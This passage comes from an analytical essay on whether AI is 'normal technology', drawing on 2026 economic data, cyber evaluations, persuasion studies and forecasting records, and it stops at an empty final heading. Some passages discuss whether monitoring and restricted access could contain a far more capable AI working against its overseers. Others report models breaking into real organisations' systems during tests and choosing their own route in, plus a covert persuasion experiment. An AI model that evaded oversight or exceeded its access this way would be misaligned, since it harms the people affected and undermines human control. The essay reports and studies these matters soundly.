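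In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of their theory, which is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits, so they don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should therefore change anyone's view of the theory. In a footnote, though, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic therefore bears on the theory more than the guide's main text suggests.

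### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at hospitals and courts, which are among the most cautious users of technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can put a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

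Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count people who have tried a product, often for something minor. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day.

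Hours of use are a sensible measure for productivity, but they can miss other kinds of influence. A government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a few minutes. Some journalists suspected this had happened in April 2025, though the government denied it. The AI Futures Project also says its forecast depends mainly on early adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy and already know how to use their products. If they can automate AI research, slow adoption by hospitals won't hold that research back. But most economic growth depends on ordinary firms, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if they are wrong about AI laboratories.

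The two sides also disagree about how long people could withhold power from a very capable system. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access would work while AI is close to human level. It thinks these measures would be about as effective against a much more capable system as a company's password policy against a national intelligence agency. The comparison seems right for a system that is far more capable than its overseers and working against them. It doesn't apply to current models, and whether it will apply to later ones depends on the growth in capability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irrelevant.

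### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced AI will probably bring about a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. They estimate that each year more efficient software lets companies run ten times as many copies of a given model, and that additional chips multiply this by 2.5, for 25-fold growth.

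Growth at that rate adds little to total research effort while AI's share is small. But once AI matched the research effort of all human scientists, total effort would grow almost as fast as AI's. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at that point and AI research effort increases only fivefold a year. After a decade, it would still be about ten million times larger.

Ten million times the research would not produce ten million times the progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. A standard growth model allows for both:

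growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below one, some research effort is duplicated, and if β is positive, discoveries get harder as technology advances. Using such a model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year.

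A rough check gives a similar answer. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold without speeding up technological progress. If making the next century's discoveries at the ordinary pace required another twentyfold rise, a 600-fold rise would leave a factor of 30 for making them ten times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of more than 10,000, so even large errors in the growth rates would matter little. The conclusion depends far more on the assumption that research effort is what limits progress.

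Growth could be faster still if AI and robots replaced other workers too. Economists often write output as:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

In the production function Y = AK^α L^(1−α), Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour, and α is about a third. Companies can build machines but not people, and doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. If machines could do all the work, companies could build labour too. Doubling both capital and labour would double output, and the extra output would pay for the next doubling. An economy whose machines could reproduce themselves every two years would grow by about 41% a year. If some of the output also paid for research that raised A, each doubling would take less time than the one before, until energy, land or something else outside the model ran short.

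Institutions would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, with political events accelerated equally. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They write that for an official who can't think any faster, it would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

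### The slowest necessary task

Other models of growth give much smaller numbers. They extend to the whole economy the limit that human judgement may place on AI research, since most products need several kinds of work and more of one kind can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose 100 people make a product, and half of their working time goes to tasks that AI can take over. If AI does these tasks instantly and for nothing, all 100 people can work on the other half. Output doubles, and no further improvement in AI can raise it again. The general formula is:

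output multiple = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the work that can't be sped up, and k is how much faster AI makes the rest.

| Share that can't be sped up | Output if AI makes the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | almost 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

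If AI cannot speed up half the work in research, research can go at most twice as fast, so making an already fast AI ten times faster adds almost nothing. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of what research currently involves, including experiments, and make that part almost instantaneous. The models that predict explosive growth in effect assume that the share AI cannot speed up falls to zero, and the disagreement is largely about how far and how soon it will fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields such as particle physics and drug development would accelerate less than mathematics.

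People can sometimes avoid a slow task instead of speeding it up. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, made many laboratory experiments unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine the structures that AlphaFold produced in one year. Researchers still need experiments to find out much of what matters for designing drugs, so the bottleneck moved to a later step.

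Narayanan and Kapoor expect the remaining bottlenecks to be hard to remove. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up most of what is easy to speed up, and that what is left often depends on regulation or coordination between organisations. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They think competition can offset the gains in law and scientific research. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write ten times as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

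The AI Futures Project doubts that these limits are as fixed as they look. Driverless cars needed decades of data, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so it argues that a system that learned as efficiently as people would not need decades. It also expects a superintelligence to be good at persuading bureaucracies to remove obstacles. Nobody has measured what share of tasks across the whole economy is stuck, and doing so in advance would be hard because which tasks are stuck depends on what AI can do.

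### The economic evidence of 2026

AI has had only a small effect on the American economy so far, and much of it has come from building AI, not using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the investment pays for imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP. Including the associated rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, got these numbers by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy without the boom. He warns in *What If*, a collection of such simulations, that this model tends to produce small responses.

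These estimates leave out productivity, so they don't measure what AI enables people to do. Furman considers the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". In July he gave a rough estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Even if all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is around 0.14 points a year, about what electricity contributed in the 1920s without spillovers and a tenth of what ICT contributed at its peak. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, far short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

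Other economists also doubt that AI has raised productivity much so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07%.

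Company surveys are consistent with this. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Furman sorts firms into three groups: some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use AI, most have not tried it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well. If the others catch up, the gains could grow considerably even if the models don't improve.

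Software development shows how a large gain on one task becomes a modest gain in finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the formula for bottlenecks implies that coding was a little over a third of the work of getting software released. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation is crude, since 180% is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as more speed.

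The job market shows a similar pattern. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising a decade later. Thompson, a journalist, thinks much of the economic evidence so far fits the idea of AI as a normal technology.

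The evidence fits that theory well but does little to rule out the alternatives. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes to begin inside AI companies, where they would barely show up in national accounts at first. Steam power also added almost nothing to British productivity for sixty years after Watt's patent.

### Hacking, proofs and persuasion

Some effects of AI, most clearly in hacking, appeared within weeks of a new model, without any firm reorganising. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

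The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where taking control requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September provide better evidence. In these, its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet.

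Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (the code that takes advantage of it). On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

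The advance in finding flaws is less certain. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's capabilities are more than hype, and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

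AI has also needed little diffusion to produce results in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI proofs of several results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*). The same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results about the difficulty of computing problems depended. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI's help, followed in November, and Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in December. Mathematicians had worked on some of these questions for generations.

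A proof is complete once someone has checked it, and a computer checked several of these results. Proofs don't require clinical trials or changes to a factory's layout. Mathematics is the kind of field in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the fastest progress. Achievements like these would not appear in the economic data at all. But a theorem has little effect on the world until people build something with it, so these proofs are stronger evidence of capability than of power.

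Persuasion lies somewhere between capability on tests and power in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating to charity costs money but isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the result doesn't strictly refute the prediction. But it does undermine the reasoning behind it, that skilled people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

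Covert persuasion has worked much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a November paper by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. A government or company that quietly biased a popular chatbot might therefore gain less than people fear. To get the larger effect, it would have to get people to discuss the subject with the chatbot, which requires their cooperation and is easier to notice.

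### The asymmetry between benefit and harm

These cases differ mainly in how many people have to cooperate before a capability has an effect. A hospital gains from AI only if its doctors, managers, insurers and regulators cooperate, while someone breaking into the hospital's computers needs a capable model and a vulnerable network. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and on how well society prepares, and that it never rested on slow diffusion.

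Criminals can also use AI before it is reliable enough for businesses, because failures hinder them less. An accounting system that worked three times in ten would be worthless. But if a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders, but an attacker can move on to another target.

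Defending against a software flaw usually requires the software's maker to write a correction and every organisation that uses the software to install it. Large technology companies can do this quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences. Defenders have some advantages, including better access to their own systems. Freely available programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and they have become mainly defensive tools. In the internet's early years, though, teenagers could bring down major websites before defences caught up.

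The asymmetry is weaker for biological weapons. A model may provide information, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and master laboratory techniques that are hard to learn from text. A government could intervene at any of these steps. Other harms, such as job losses, the spread of AI companions and a gradual loss of human skills, would come more slowly because they depend on wide adoption, as most economic benefits do. Some benefits need almost no adoption, such as a mathematical proof or a correction that a browser installs automatically.

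Regulators can therefore treat weak productivity figures as good evidence that governments have time to adapt tax and labour policy, but the figures are almost no help in judging whether the next model will let a small group attack a power grid. Likewise, a frightening result in a hacking test doesn't show that mass unemployment is near.

A company can delay the faster harms by withholding a model, but so far the delays have been short. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, then two months later released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones, so when one company restricts a model, defenders get a head start of about that length.

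### Where current AI ranks

Current AI is clearly more autonomous than any earlier technology, since the best models can work out on their own how to do a task that takes a skilled person a week. Several of the models that broke into real companies chose their own way in, although people had given them the goal.

AI may already do more than any earlier technology to increase one person's ability to attack computers, since one person can now direct skills that previously took years to acquire. It probably doesn't surpass earlier technologies in how much physical harm it lets one person do. As a means of producing other technologies, AI has no rival in some parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it is probably speeding up AI research. It has not yet sped up science and engineering as a whole to a comparable degree.

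AI trails on the other measures. More than a billion people use it, but electricity and computers are used in more parts of life, and more firms depend on them. AI contributes about a tenth as much to economic growth as ICT did at its peak. It is far less destructive than the hydrogen bomb, though it might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or disable systems that millions of people need to stay alive.

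If "more powerful" means more autonomous, OpenAI's claim is already true. Measured by economic output, the claim would become true only if AI passed ICT's peak contribution. That would take more growth than Furman expects but much less than models of explosive growth imply. Measured by destructive capacity, the claim is still a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

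## What critics mean by calling the claim speculative

Critics often use "speculative" to describe forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built. They may mean that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, that the predicted dates keep moving, or that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. Others mean that the people making the claim profit from it, or that it distracts from harms AI already causes. These complaints need separate answers, and most could be correct even if the claim is true.

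### Probabilities without a basis

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, as the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but it would describe current AI and not the future technology that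 people worry about.

A forecaster can sometimes calculate a risk without past cases by using a well-tested theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) gives the example of physicists at Los Alamos, who had to consider before the first atomic test in 1945 whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They could conclude that it was safe because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

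That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction), who spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

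A forecaster's record reveals little about their skill at judging rare events, so trusting the people with the best records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty is only 0.0001 points if nothing happens. Saying 50% about any ordinary event brings a penalty of 0.25 points, as much as 2,500 of those exaggerated warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than a perfect forecaster. Early results from the tournament are consistent with this. After 38 of its 172 questions had been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported almost no correlation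 between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that estimates of extinction risk are speculative. A figure like 10% is a guess, and multiplying it by billions of deaths only produces another guess. But their argument doesn't show that the risk is small. As one reader commented under the essay, the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that principle about government provides no information about AI.

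The argument also doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's claim, since AI could be more powerful than any earlier technology without killing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they object to badly chosen milestones. For example, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but they thought the question's test of parity, performance in graduate exams, was too weak to matter for policy.

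Forecasters could also report how much they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the chance could be as low as one in six, if the unseen faces are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lowest figure belief and the highest plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

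For AI, the gap can be very wide. Two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One has no doubts about the evidence and thinks a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other has almost no evidence, and assigns a weight of 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 against it, and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. The events of 2026 narrowed the gap slightly. People now know that AI agents can break into real companies during a test and that AI is probably speeding up AI research, though neither fact yields a probability of extinction.

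### Dates that keep moving

If forecasters can postpone a prediction whenever its date comes near, no observation can count against it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) challenges the AI Futures Project on its dates. He points out that the group's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, named 2027 as the most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

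The year a forecaster considers most likely for an event can be earlier than the year by which they think it will probably have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 55% over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the date with even chances on either side (the median) is after 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several newspapers compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

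The same post lists the forecasts that two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have made over the years for when AGI will arrive. Some of the early forecasts are reconstructed from answers to slightly different questions.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | 2070 | 52 |
| | Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| | November 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
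| | December 2022 | 2027 | 5 |
| | January 2025 | 2027 | 2 |
| | January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| | July 2022 | 2050 | 28 |
| | January 2024 | 2038 | 14 |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| | January 2026 | Start of 2035 | 9 |

Both forecast dates moved much earlier until early 2025, later during that year, and earlier again in 2026. The most recent change was the November forecast of automated AI researchers in 2027. Because the forecasters revise their dates in both directions, they are at least responding to something. If they simply postponed AGI each year, it would always stay the same number of years away.

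However, forecasters have a lot of freedom in how they respond to new evidence. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than expected. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. No measurement determines the required horizon, and nobody can check the estimate until AI has automated coding.

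A forecast with a clear definition and a near date can soon be proved wrong. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined that phrase precisely enough to test and put the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%. Redwood works on AI safety, so this criticism came from people who take the dangers seriously. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had also made predictions about the years leading up to that date.

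AI 2027 made dated predictions that can be checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group graded its own predictions, but they are public, so anyone can repeat the grading. It is fair to call a claim speculative if it says only that superintelligence will come eventually, because it can never be shown to be wrong. That criticism doesn't apply to a dated forecast, though someone who keeps missing dates deserves less trust about the next one.

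### The record of AI forecasts

People have now made enough dated predictions about AI to compare with what happened. Two large collections are the 2022 tournament and a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior and worried about AI, predicted developments in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the survey's results. The table includes forecasts from both collections, plus one each from Cotra and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

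| Subject of the forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| The same | Subject experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, by the end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, by the end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 81% |
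| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annual rate of AI revenue by mid-2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $100 billion | At most $60 billion by March 2026 |
| 50% time horizon of the best model at the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November |

The superforecasters' underestimate doesn't seem to come from general pessimism about technology. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend, which somewhat supports extrapolating METR's time horizons.

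In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario describing each year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 entirely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of entirely correct predictions fell from 7 in 9 for 2022 to 7 in 16 for 2024. The sole grader called the scoring subjective, but the scenario's overall pace of progress seems about right. Some errors underestimated progress. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

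In January 2026 Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. A month later, after METR estimated a horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned the forecast as too low in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is close to the top of the January range and well below the February guess. Cotra probably underestimated progress the first time and then overcorrected, although METR's measurements at this length are uncertain.

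AI's results in video games were similarly surprising. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which in August checked ten predictions for the year, judged that one about Pokémon had apparently been falsified. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after several months of play, and a month later a newer Claude model finished another game in the series in about 50 hours.

Sceptics have made predictions too. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, lists some of Pinker's in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome errors such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this sum the following year. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but by METR's measure it has done so.

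The most famous overestimates are about whole jobs. Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists was wrong, at least on its timetable. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. AI 2027 predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* notes that Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open. The revenue shortfall in the table comes from *How did Leo do*, where one commenter thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad.

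Forecasters have more often underestimated what models could do on well-defined tasks and overestimated how quickly AI would replace people in a job. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think AGI will come early, and more useful at the rate expected by people who think it will come late. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data also fits this pattern. Revenue doesn't, since the companies earned about twice what even the unusually worried people in the survey expected. In the same survey, people who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

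### Extraordinary claims and Bayes' rule

The saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, starts the case for scepticism from this principle. Very unusual things seldom happen, and the largest and fastest transformation in history would be very unusual. Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence needed to overcome such a low starting probability:

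odds after the evidence = odds before × (P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false))

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of one to four. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A rough starting point is to count the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the only two comparable transformations in 10,000 years. That is two in a thousand decades, or a 0.2% chance in any decade.

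Suppose that believers in the claim make a series of predictions, each with a 60% chance of success if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each success triples the odds that the claim is true. The probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8% after two successes, 14% after four, 59% after six and 93% after eight. Each failure halves the odds, because failure has a 40% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. A run of fairly ordinary successes can therefore amount to extraordinary evidence, provided that people also count the failures.

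Ratios of this size occur in practice. Across four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, subject experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5. For the Mathematical Olympiad, the ratio was 3.7. These results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but the ratios aren't likelihood ratios for OpenAI's claim, since many of the experts presumably rejected it.

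Successes also can't each be counted as independent evidence, because one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science at once. If four successes share a cause, together they may multiply the odds by only three instead of 81, and the initial probability of 0.2% would rise to 0.6% instead of 14%.

A successful prediction supports a view only if the rival view made the outcome less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to become far more capable, so a gold medal in mathematics does little to separate their view from the AI Futures Project's. Better evidence comes from questions on which the two sides disagree, such as whether AI can accelerate its own development or transform the economy within a few years. The acceleration at Anthropic favours the AI Futures Project because, although it surprised both sides, it was less surprising on that group's view. The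 weak productivity figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor, but only slightly, since most forecasts of a transformation put it later than 2026.

People can agree on all this and still reach different conclusions because they start from different probabilities. Someone who starts at one in a million needs 13 successes at three to one to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 0.2% needs six. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates about whether AGI would transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology rather than about AI itself. The tournament offers some support for this, because few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

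A low starting probability is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence, but not to ignore that evidence when it comes. A sceptic should be able to say roughly how many correct predictions would be enough to change their mind.

### Speakers who profit from the claim

AI companies have an incentive to describe their products as enormously powerful, because doing so attracts investors and customers and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) considers people in the industry less reliable commentators because they work there. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a related charge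 against technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Pitcher (2026), who sides with President Trump on this point, suspects in *AI alarmism is all too human* that someone in the industry issues a new warning of doom whenever AI drops out of the news.

If these critics are right about the motive, people should give less weight to what the companies say. Suppose a company would announce that it was close to building the most powerful technology in history whether or not this was true. By Bayes' rule, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of one and should leave a listener exactly as confident as before. The listener should become less confident only if there is reason to think the company was more likely to say this if it was false. Similarly, a used-car dealer's commission is a good reason to have a mechanic inspect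 the car, but it isn't evidence that the engine is broken.

Some of the evidence about AI has already been inspected. Computers have checked several of the proofs that AI produced, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who profits from it. METR's assessment of Anthropic was only partial, but its estimate of the acceleration was at least as high as the company's public one, so it gave no sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI published its agents' failures as well as their successes. Suspicion is more justified where only a company can see the evidence, as with staff surveys and unreleased models.

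Bias can also come from people's prior beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Many forecasters were already worried about existential risk before they started forecasting. An academic who owns no shares can still have this bias, so a professor's agreement with a company is weaker confirmation than it may look.

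The suspicion that companies support regulation to hurt their rivals has to be checked for each proposed rule. A law restricting AI models that anyone can download would hurt competitors of the companies that sell access to their own models. A law that bound only a handful of rich laboratories, as OpenAI's Lehane proposed, would cost OpenAI more than it would cost a start-up. Even that law might benefit OpenAI, for instance by reassuring customers, but OpenAI's support for it doesn't show that it would.

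### Distraction from present harms

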